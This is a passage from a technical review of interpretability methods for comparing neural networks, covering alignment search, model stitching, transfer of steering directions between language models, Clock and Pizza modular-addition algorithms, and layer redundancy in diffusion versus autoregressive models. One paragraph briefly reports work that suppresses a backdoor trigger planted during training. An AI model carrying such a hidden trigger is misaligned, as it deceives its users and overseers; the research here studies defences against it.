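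Sutter and colleagues show that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and end with Kristi giving something to someone, and the model has to name Juana. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that couldn't do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance on the task and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained.

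Random networks are therefore a useful control, as they are for probes. Geiger and colleagues had already tried DAS on untrained networks for the equality task. Accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, because a wide random layer gives the search more to choose from. Testing on new inputs is also useful. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences used names absent from training, which an ordinary split of the data would not have revealed.

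Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it isn't connected to anything later in the model, so the model behaves as before. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

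Suppose the neuron holds −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb direction holds −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1). We take "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, and swap along the diagonal between the neuron and the verb direction, (1, 1)/√2. The source's component along the diagonal is 2/√2 and the base's is −4/√2, so the swap adds 6/√2 times the diagonal direction, which is (3, 3). The representation for "the man" becomes (0, 2), and the model continues with "are". Gender appears to control the number of the verb, although the model never uses the neuron.

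Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using DAS with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model uses a variable as the algorithm does. It also doesn't single out one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the result that a single network can match many algorithms.

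The gender example is easy to catch, because replacing "man" with "woman" in the text doesn't change the verb. An unused copy of the subject's number in the extra neuron would be harder to catch, because a swap along the diagonal and a change of subject in the text would both produce the right verb. We can detect this case by silencing only that neuron during an ordinary run. The verb stays correct, which shows that the model was getting the number from somewhere else.

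## Checking that two models use the information in the same way

Interventions inside each model can show that both use a piece of information, but not that they use it in the same computation. Researchers usually test for the same computation by putting one model's activity into the other and checking whether the second model still works as it should.

### Stitching

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. Researchers freeze the early layers of one network, the sender, and the later layers of another, the receiver, and train only the small map s between them. If f(x) is the sender's representation of an input and g is the receiver's readout, the stitched network computes

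g(s(f(x)))

The map has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. Most researchers use an affine map, which multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant. They usually train it on the task loss, adjusting it so that the stitched network gives as many right answers as possible. They then compare the stitched network's accuracy with the receiver's own.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues showed in 2021 that a single affine map can stitch together image networks that differ only in their random starting points, with surprisingly little loss of performance. Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak found similar results that year. They argued that networks with very different internal representations could not be stitched together, and that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

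A successful stitch shows that a readout trained for one model can work with another model's representation, which a similarity score can't show. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two kinds of evidence by showing that the similarity of two models' kernels can be used to bound the error after stitching. It also suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the stitching map learns by itself.

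### What a perfect stitch proves

Call the sender's representation Z₁, the receiver's own representation Z₂ and the right answer Y. A stitch is perfect if the receiver's average loss is the same with s(Z₁) as with Z₂. Almudévar and Ortega state that, if the readout is ideal for Z₂ and any map is allowed, a perfect stitch exists exactly when

I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = 0

In words, Z₁ already holds everything that Z₂ holds about the task.

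This condition is enough because, for each value of Z₁, the map can draw a value of Z₂ at random from those that occur with it, in the same proportions. Z₂ contains no information about Y beyond what Z₁ contains, so the drawn value is related to Y in the same way as the real one, and the loss is the same.

The converse needs a qualification, because equal loss shows that the sender holds as much information about the task as the receiver, but it may not be the same information. Suppose an input consists of three independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the task is to report the majority. The sender holds only the first number and the receiver only the second. Each number matches the majority three times out of four, so the receiver's ideal readout gives its number a probability of 0.75. If the stitch passes the sender's number straight through, the loss stays at 0.81 bits,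 so the stitch is perfect, as is the one in the other direction. But someone who had both numbers would know the majority for certain whenever they agreed, and the loss would fall to 0.5 bits. The equivalence does hold if the receiver always gives the correct answer a probability of 1, because a perfect stitch then shows that the sender's representation also determines the answer.

A single stitch also tests only one direction. In Almudévar and Ortega's example, a layer's input always stitches into its output, because the layer itself is the map, but the reverse is likely to fail, because the layer may have discarded information. They therefore divide each stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's original accuracy and report the lower ratio of the two directions.

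### Stitches that use the wrong information

The main weakness of stitching in practice is that the map can give the receiver activations it can classify, whatever those activations originally meant. Suppose a sender encodes only x₁, and the receiver is Network 2 from the toy example, which outputs the second entry of its hidden layer. If we train the stitch to make the output equal x₁, it will write x₁ into the second entry, and the output will always be correct, even though Network 2 normally outputs x₂, which the sender doesn't encode.

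Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, produced this in trained image networks. One network had learned to classify handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to use shape. Another had learned to classify the background colour and ignore the digit. They tested the networks on images where the colour matched the digit, with every 0 on red, every 1 on green and so on. On these images, the colour network could be stitched into the digit network at every layer they tried, and the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone.

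The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained only on grey digits. They also trained and tested the stitch on colour patches, matching each colour to one digit class. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the stitched network reached 100% at every layer, although its input contained no digits.

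Smith and colleagues also tested stitching without a sender. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to make thousands of artificial representations, which stitched fully into the digit network. Similar clusters stitched into a large network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 100% accuracy at the later layers. Accuracy fell when more noise made the clusters overlap. The researchers conclude that stitching succeeds largely because the sender's representations form well-separated clusters, which needn't come from the same features of the input.

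They also stitched one digit network to itself, with the labels shifted by one so that a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, especially at later layers. If stitching lets a network's representation of a 7 be used as its representation of an 8, a successful stitch doesn't show which contents of two networks correspond.

Testing both directions doesn't solve the problem. At some layers, stitching the digit network into the colour network also gave higher accuracy than the colour network alone, so each network would count as better than the other.

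In the experiments with colour patches and noise, unlike in ordinary stitching, the stitch learns a different task from the receiver's. Smith and colleagues did this to remove any shared information. But the first experiment used the ordinary procedure, and real data often contain several cues that occur together. One remedy is to test the stitched network on inputs where the cues conflict, such as a 7 on the background usually paired with 3.

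### Matching the receiver's normal activity

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, examined the activity that these maps send to the receiver. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers to classify everyday images. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's normal activity from unusual activity. The detector could usually separate the stitched activity completely from the receiver's own, even though the stitched network was accurate. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself, although training started from a map that changed nothing, which would have been perfect.

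They compared this with direct matching, which never sees the task's labels. If h(x) is the receiver's own activity for an input, direct matching chooses the map that minimises the average of

‖s(f(x)) − h(x)‖

We can then score the match by the remaining distance or by the stitched network's accuracy. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the stitched network's activity also looked normal.

Two checks show how much the choice of method matters. A layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer in its network. If two networks differ only in their random starting points, a layer in the first should also be more similar to the corresponding layer in the second than to any of the second's other layers. The table shows how often each method passed.

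| Method | Finds itself, ResNet (%) | Finds itself, transformer (%) | Finds its counterpart, ResNet (%) | Finds its counterpart, transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on task loss | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
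| Random guess | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Stitches trained on task loss often failed even to match a layer with itself. No method was good at finding corresponding layers in the transformers, so the second check may be too strict for networks whose neighbouring layers do similar things. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers and say it is unclear how general the problem is.

Direct matching would probably have rejected the stitch from colour patches to digits. A digit network's normal response to a patch of red differs from its response to a 0, so a map that reproduced the normal response would not make the network answer "0".

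Direct matching can also be too strict. Suppose the receiver's layer holds (10·x₁, x₂) and its readout uses only x₂. A sender that holds only x₂ leaves 99% of the variance unmatched, but the output is still right. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the general criticism that direct matching ignores which directions the later layers need. It proposes training the map so that the receiver's activity looks normal in every layer from the stitch to the one before the output. It also attributes the failures that Smith and colleagues found to standard stitching not testing which changes to the input each model ignores. For example, the digit network ignores a change of background, and the colour network ignores a change of digit.

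Balogh and Jelasity still consider training on task loss suitable for showing that two representations are *not* functionally similar, since even such a permissive method has failed. Smith and colleagues disagree because training may have missed a good map, and their results support this. The random clusters separated the classes equally well wherever they entered the ImageNet network, but the stitched network was under 5% accurate at the first two places and almost perfect at the third. *Model Stitching*, a 2022 paper by Adriano Hernandez and colleagues, had already reported successful stitching between distant layers of small image networks, which is hard to explain by similarity.

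### Model Alignment Search

A stitch replaces the receiver's whole representation. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) combines stitching with distributed alignment search. Its method, MAS, learns a rotation for each of two models so that the same entries of the rotated representations carry the same variable in both. The models' weights stay fixed.

Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the two rotations, each of which may also rescale the representation by a single factor. Let D be a matrix that keeps the chosen entries and sets the rest to 0. To move the variable from model 2 into model 1, we compute

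h_new = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D) Q₁ h_base + D Q₂ h_source]

This is the swap from distributed alignment search, except that each model has its own rotation. Model 1 then continues from h_new, which keeps Model 1's own values everywhere outside the chosen entries.

Suppose the variable is a count. Model 1 has processed three objects, and model 2, on another input, has processed five. After the swap, model 1 should behave as if it had processed five. Training adjusts both rotations until the models produce the outputs expected after such swaps.

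It does this for four kinds of swap at once: from model 1 to model 2, from model 2 to model 1, between two inputs within model 1, and between two inputs within model 2. Grant scores each kind by the share of new trials in which the model gets every predictable output right, and reports the lowest of the four scores. A map therefore fails if it works in only one direction between the models, or if the variable it finds can't be swapped between inputs within one model.

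MAS also needs fewer maps than stitching when there are many models. Stitching ten models in both directions takes 90 maps, one for each ordered pair, while MAS needs ten rotations.

A rotation trained in only one direction doesn't work in reverse. Grant tested this because researchers can often record a brain's activity but not alter it. When the training used only the outputs of the model that could be altered, swaps into the other model mostly failed. They worked much better after Grant added a second objective that moved the altered representation closer to activity recorded when the variables had the intended values.

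### Networks that count

Grant tested the method on small networks that count. In the main task, a network reads between one and 20 objects of three kinds, followed by a trigger, and must then give one response per object and stop. In a variant, the same symbol stands for both the objects and the responses. In the modulo task, the number of responses must equal the remainder after dividing the number of objects by four, so five objects require one response. In the rounding task, it must equal the number of objects rounded to the nearest multiple of three, so four objects require three responses. The networks were over 99.99% accurate before Grant compared them.

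These tasks show why the worst direction matters. A network that does the modulo task may keep a full count and reduce it at the end, or keep only the remainder as it goes. If it keeps only the remainder, a full count from another network may contain all the information it uses. But the remainder can't replace the other network's full count, because five objects and nine objects leave the same remainder.

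Most of the networks were GRUs, which read one symbol at a time and update a single list of numbers. Grant could successfully swap the count in every direction between GRUs trained on the main task from different starting points. Grant could also swap this count with the number of operations remaining in GRUs trained on arithmetic, but swaps with the running total worked less well. The total can reach 20, while the number of operations only reaches ten. When Grant restricted the totals to ten or less to match, the swaps worked much better, but still not as well as those with the number of operations. This suggests that the arithmetic networks represent a number they count down differently from a number they add to.

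Swap success matched similarity scores least well in transformers. In an earlier version of the paper, two transformers trained on the main task had an RSA of 0.80 after the first layer, but swaps there succeeded in only 10.8% of trials. At the input embeddings, where each representation carries just one symbol, swaps succeeded in 97.8% of trials, though RSA was no higher than 0.69.

This doesn't show that the two transformers count in different ways. A GRU has to keep its count in its current state, but a transformer can look back at all the earlier symbols and recompute the answer at each step. If it does, no single position holds the count, so a swap at one position can't transfer it. Grant's later version includes a form of the test that replaces the activity at every position up to a chosen point.

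In GRUs trained on the single-symbol variant of the task, stitching with a one-way linear map moved the count from one network to another, but MAS did not. Other experiments had already found that these GRUs have no count that can be exchanged between two inputs of the same network.

Grant offers a possible explanation of how the one-way map could work anyway. Suppose each network stores the number of objects in one direction and the number of responses so far in another, and stops when the pair crosses a curved boundary. After five objects and three responses, two responses remain. A linear map can calculate this remainder from the first network's activity, write "two objects, no responses" into the second network, and discard everything else. The second network then correctly gives two more responses, although neither network stores the number remaining. Swaps within a model prevent this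 because they leave the model's other activity in place.

### Moving directions between language models

Tests on large language models more often transfer a direction from one model, A, to another, B, than exchange a variable. To get a direction v for a concept, we subtract A's average representation on prompts without the concept from its average on prompts with it. We also fit a linear map M from A's representations to B's, as for transferring a probe. We then add Mv to B's activity while it generates text. If the concept is refusal, B should refuse more often.

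In 2025, Youcheng Huang and colleagues reported that directions mapped in this way can control another language model's behaviour. The same map also worked for concepts that were not used to fit it, and directions from small models could steer larger ones. That same year, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues transferred directions that made models refuse harmful requests or stop responding to a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training. They used models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

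These results are stronger evidence that the two models use the information in the same way than results from a stitch trained on task loss. The map learns to match B's normal activity, so when it also works for a new concept, it can't have learned to produce that particular behaviour. The same is true of the rotation Murphy and Brostow used to change a dog to an elephant in a second model's answer, since they fitted it on other words.

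As with interventions inside one model, we have to compare the effect with that of a random direction. We also need to compare it with the effect of a direction found in B itself, which shows how much change was possible. Neither comparison shows that B relies on the direction when it isn't being steered, so swapping a variable between real inputs is a stricter test.

Swaps are harder to design for ordinary text because we have no simple algorithm that predicts what a model should write next. Grant addresses this in an experiment on copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, some fine-tuned on toxic text and others on non-toxic text. After a swap, the receiving model should continue with the words the source model wrote. This tests all the influences on the continuation together, so it can't isolate one variable.

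### What a successful transfer leaves open

A swap can succeed because a variable plays the same role in two models, even if they derive it from different things. In the toy networks, for example, the variable can be "the number to report", which is x₁ in Network 1 and x₂ in Network 2. Q₁ leaves the hidden layer as it is, Q₂ exchanges its two entries, and we swap the first entry. If we move the variable from Network 2 into Network 1, Network 1 outputs the source's x₂, just as Network 2 would have. All four kinds of swap give the right output every time, so MAS gives a perfect score to two networks whose ordinary outputs are uncorrelated.

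The score is correct for that variable, since both networks hold a number to report and then report it. The colour and digit networks could pass a swap of "the class to report" for the same reason. To find the difference between Network 1 and Network 2, we have to define the variable by the input. If we change x₂ in the input, the variable changes in Network 2 but not in Network 1.

Two models may also derive a variable from the same inputs by different steps, as do the two networks that compute XOR, one from OR and AND and the other from "only a" and "only b". If each network passed its answer to a further layer that stored it in a single entry, swaps of that entry would succeed in both directions, and the variable would depend on a and b in the same way in both networks. Only a swap one layer earlier could reveal the difference, because no map can turn either network's hidden layer into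 the other's.

A claim that two models use information in the same way therefore has to name the variables at which the models match, and it covers only those variables. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study the wider question of whether two models share one algorithmic explanation, and point out that the field has no precise notion of what makes such an explanation valid. A researcher can still make progress by writing down two rival algorithms for the same task, finding an intermediate variable that only one of them contains, and testing each model for that variable.

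## A worked case: networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). It is one of the few tasks for which researchers have fully specified two rival algorithms and then tested trained networks for each.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each network receives two numbers from 0 to 58, scores each of the 59 possible answers, and picks the one with the highest score. Each number has its own adjustable vector, called its embedding, which at the start contains no information about the order of the numbers. They trained the networks on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and kept only those that got all the other pairs right.

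### Numbers on a circle

After training, the embeddings often form circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number n sits at the angle

k · n · 360° / p

where p is the modulus. A clock face has p = 12 and k = 1, so each number is 30° further round than the last. With k = 5 the step is 150°, and the numbers come in a different order. A network usually has several circles at once, in different dimensions of the embedding.

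*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes this as a robust regularity and lists seven studies that found it. But only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their strict standard for a circle, and some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### The Clock algorithm

Neel Nanda and colleagues had described one way to add on a circle, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. It adds the two numbers' angles. For 8 + 6 (mod 12), it adds 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

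A network stores coordinates, not angles. On the clock face, 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is (−1, 0). To add angles A and B, the network needs

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

which here give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60°. The score for each answer is the inner product of this point with the answer's own position. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

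These formulas multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it weights one piece of information by a number computed from another.

### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. For 8 and 6, the average is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60° again, so the answer is 2.

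Doubling the midpoint's angle works because the midpoint always lies on the line through the centre at half the sum of the two angles, on one side or the other. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30° on the rim. The midpoint of 11 and 3 is also at 30°, but only halfway out, and the midpoint of 8 and 6 is across the centre at 210°. All three pairs add up to 2, and doubling sends both 30° and 210° to 60°. The name comes from the slices in this picture, because the network has to work out which opposite pair contains the midpoint.

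The network can double an angle t without multiplying its inputs, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and a similar formula, with the axes turned by 45°, approximates sin 2t. Applied to (−0.75, −0.43), the two formulas give (0.32, 0.61). This point is at 63° instead of 60°, still far closer to 2 than to 3. Absolute values are easy for these networks, whose hidden units pass on positive inputs and output 0 for negative ones. Two such units make an absolute value.

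*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how trained networks do the doubling. Each hidden unit responds most to midpoints in one direction and raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. Many units are spread around the circle, and their sum approximates an integral that gives the right scores. The approximation error was 3% to 5% in the network they studied most closely.

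If C is the angle of a candidate answer, the two algorithms give it these scores:

Clock: cos(A + B − C)

Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

That factor is zero for opposite numbers. On the clock face, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle to double. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9. The right answers are 8, 10 and 0, but Pizza computes the same midpoint for all three pairs and gives every answer a score of 0. Clock can still find the right answer because it adds the angles. For 1 and 7, 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8.

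When two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, their midpoint is so close to the centre that small errors can change the answer. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59. Extra circles help because a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

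Some of the extra circles repair this failure directly. On a second circle that turns twice as fast, by 60° per number, 1 and 7 both sit at 60°, so their midpoint is on the rim. The opposite point, 240°, is the position of 8 on the first circle. Similarly, 2 and 8 both sit at 120° on the second circle, and the opposite point, 300°, is the position of 10 on the first.

### Telling the networks apart

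Zhong and colleagues compared two networks. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer with learned attention. In the other, they fixed the attention to always give both numbers the same weight, which leaves it no way to multiply them. Both networks were perfectly accurate, and both scored about 99.8% on a measure of how circular the embeddings are. Since Zhong and colleagues could not distinguish the networks by their answers or embeddings, they looked at the computation in between.

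Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to a small shift in each of the two embeddings. If a network uses only the average of the two points, as in Pizza, it responds the same way to either shift and the measure is 100%. In the Clock formula, the effect of shifting one point depends on where the other one is. The two responses point in directions that differ by the angle between the inputs, so their similarity averages 0 over all pairs. The fixed-attention network scored 99.37% and the learned-attention network 33.36%, which is far from Pizza but also higher than a pure Clock would give.

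The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses the score of the correct answer. In Pizza, this score depends on how far apart the two numbers are: 0.87 for 8 and 6, 0.5 for 11 and 3, and 0 for 1 and 7. Zhong and colleagues took the standard deviation of the score among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided it by the standard deviation over all pairs. A result near 0 means that the difference between the numbers explains nearly all the variation in the score. The result was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the learned-attention network.

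They also reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to one circle at a time and compared its outputs with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. The 75% doesn't show that the network is partly a Clock, because the formulas overlap heavily. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial outputs from each formula and found that the other formula explained 81% of the variance in those outputs.

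The most convincing evidence is the errors the networks made with a single circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, as Pizza predicts, while the learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at different points between fixed and learned. The measures switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. After several attempts, they also trained a very wide network with ordinary attention that was a Pizza, so the architecture doesn't fully determine the result. Some networks may be hybrids that use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

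A network with fixed attention can produce output that resembles a Clock's. Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fitted the full output of their Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). When they counted only the contribution of the absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better (0.99 against 0.85). The difference came from smaller components at twice each main frequency, which correct the failure on opposite numbers. Zhong and colleagues would have missed this correction when they compared their networks with the formulas, because they isolated one circle at a time. Their networks may also have relied on it less, since they trained with much stronger weight decay, which they think removes the circles that make the correction.

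### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. In the earlier example, 8 + 6 = 14, the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2.

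This doesn't work directly for 59, because 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller moduli. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with circles. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on it. The numbers come in a different order on each circle, so only the right answer is in the group on every circle. A few circles are enough, and the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

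They found this logarithmic growth in both kinds of transformer and in plain feed-forward networks. They also found that the input to nearly every hidden unit in the first layer is close to a wave in one number plus a wave in the other:

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. In feed-forward networks, they could replace the units with fitted waves and keep the accuracy at 100% over a wide range of training settings.

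This is good evidence that the networks share an overall strategy, but the shared description is loose. By the reasoning of McCracken and colleagues' proof, any hidden unit that computes a wave picks out a group of nearby numbers, so almost any network that adds with waves would fit. They don't deny that the details differ. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "algorithm". They point out that earlier papers used the word for what a network does on a single circle, while they use it for the strategy of the whole network.

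### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, also challenge the contrast between Clock and Pizza on a single circle. They downloaded the original networks and, for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, looked at the inputs to the hidden units that share a frequency. If attention had already added the angles, as Clock requires, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. If it had only averaged the embeddings, the points would fill a disc.

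They found a disc in both networks, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance in each. In both, the hidden units responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had treated this pattern as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also consider networks in which every hidden unit receives a wave in each number. They prove that the points form a disc if the two shifts φ and φ′ are equal, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps the two angles separate, if the shifts are independent. Neither case can produce a circle. When they trained 703 networks of each of four designs, the shifts in both kinds of transformer were mostly equal or nearly so. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

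### What survives of the contrast

The disc in the original network is strong evidence against the simplest account of Clock, in which attention finishes adding the angles before the hidden units receive any input. But the two networks may still differ in ways that matter, because the remaining 1% of the variance could contain part of a Clock, just as the hard features took up little variance in networks that relied on them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that, with learned attention, a few hidden units in the first layer also carry a wave in the sum of the two numbers, the term that Clock computes. They describe attention as a weak source of multiplication. One could remove this term from the learned-attention network and see whether the network starts to fail on nearly opposite numbers.

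The old measures also still separate the two designs, though not in every case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the distributions of each measure using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Between fixed and learned attention, the statistic was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, but at most about 0.03 for the shifts of the hidden units. They conclude that the two designs are very close on all measures, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.78, a gap they class as very strong.

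So, at least in these networks, the two algorithms differ only in degree, in how much the network multiplies its inputs and how much its scores depend on the distance between them. Researchers haven't agreed on this reading. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, still cites Clock and Pizza as proof that one task can have several algorithmic solutions.

### Stating the level of description

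Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and suggest that all four designs add two angles, but by different routes. One of the designs is a feed-forward network that receives the two embeddings side by side, and its hidden layer forms a torus. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc, but no map can turn the disc back into the torus, because the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) share a point on the disc but have separate points on the torus. This network therefore differs from the transformers in its hidden layer but not in the overall function it computes.

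Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary programs. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. To get from 14 and 4 to 2 and 4, one version divides 14 by 4 and keeps the remainder, while another subtracts 4 three times. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. On a very simple machine that performs division by repeated subtraction, the difference disappears. A 2025 paper with the same title proposes measuring a distance between programs. It rejects equal outputs as too loose a test, since an efficient program and a brute-force search can give the same answers, and identical code as too strict.

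A claim that two networks use a representation in the same way can likewise be both true and false unless it states a level of description. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three transformers from different starting points to add modulo 53. In all three, adding 1 to an input rotated the part of the representation that the task depends on, but the networks used different frequencies and different numbers of them. With further training under weight decay, they gained frequencies until they had nearly all of the 26 possible, although they did not need the added ones to get the answers right. The networks therefore use the representation in the same way if the claim is only that they add by rotation, but not if it specifies the frequencies.

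The useful level depends on what someone wants to predict. Sager and colleagues say that two networks have the same algorithm if both add by means of waves. By that standard, changing how training distributes the learning signal across hidden units left the algorithm the same, but it raised the number of units the networks used from about 154 of 256 to about 254. CKA did not reveal this change, since it was higher between the two kinds of network (0.69) than between networks trained in the ordinary way from different starting points (0.57). The networks that used more units were more robust when the researchers deleted units at random, while the more concentrated ones learned modular subtraction about twice as fast. Someone who knew only that the networks shared an algorithm could have predicted their answers to addition problems, but not these differences in robustness and learning speed.

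## What the tests have found in language models trained in different ways

The addition networks all learned one task with one kind of training objective. The Platonic representation hypothesis is the broader claim that models converge even when their objectives differ. Language models are well suited to testing it, because two quite different objectives now produce capable models from the same kind of text.

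Autoregressive models learn to predict the next token, and they read and write from left to right. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The share of tokens hidden during training is random, from almost none to almost all. To generate text, the model starts with a row of masks and fills in some of them at each step.

LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, was trained with masks from the start. Dream and DiffuLLaMA began with the finished weights of autoregressive models, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 respectively, and were then trained further with masks. If Dream resembles Qwen2.5, it may have inherited the resemblance, so only models trained from scratch, like LLaDA, can show that separate training runs converge.

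### How representations change from layer to layer

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Dream by measuring the cosine similarity between each token's representations at adjacent layers. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 of 32 layers and then fell. Qwen2.5 showed no such plateau, and Dream's similarities were close to Qwen2.5's at every depth.

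Cosine similarity can be high just because all representations share a large common component. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) checks for this in LLaDA with linear CKA, which subtracts the average representation first. Nearby layers were still more similar than distant ones.

These measurements suggest that LLaDA and Qwen2.5 divide computation differently among their layers. They don't show whether the two models encode the same things, because they compare layers only within one model. Goel and colleagues tested the difference in how the models divide computation by skipping the few layers that changed the representation least, without skipping two in a row. The table gives the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

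| Model | 2 layers skipped (%) | 4 layers skipped (%) | 6 layers skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 102 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 85 | 43 | 5 |
| Dream, base | 78 | 65 | 17 |
| Dream, instruction-tuned | 85 | 29 | 4 |

Skipping six of LLaDA's layers saves 18.75% of the computation. The 92% is an average, and on HumanEval, one of the programming benchmarks, LLaDA kept only 83%. The gap isn't explained by six layers being a larger share of Qwen2.5, which has 28, because LLaDA still kept 74% on average with a quarter of its layers skipped.

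The plateau doesn't fully explain LLaDA's tolerance for losing layers either. With six layers removed at random, LLaDA kept 77% of its score on grade-school mathematics and 36% of its score on HumanEval. Qwen2.5 kept 6% and 3%, even though the six layers it lost were the ones that seemed most redundant.

Converting an autoregressive model to diffusion doesn't seem to give it LLaDA's tolerance for skipped layers. The instruction-tuned Dream did no better than the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with two layers skipped, and worse with four. Goel and colleagues conclude that diffusion training partly restructures an autoregressive model, because the base version of Dream degrades more gradually than Qwen2.5. But the Qwen2.5 they used is instruction-tuned, so the instruction-tuned Dream is a closer match for it than the base version.

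They attribute the tolerance for missing layers to the diffusion objective, but they tested only one diffusion model trained from scratch, LLaDA, which also differs from Qwen2.5 in its data and architecture. Llama 3, whose architecture *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) describes as similar to LLaDA's, would be a closer comparison. LLaDA also makes many passes over a text and can leave the tokens it predicts with least confidence until later, which may limit the damage from a missing layer.

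### Circuits before and after conversion

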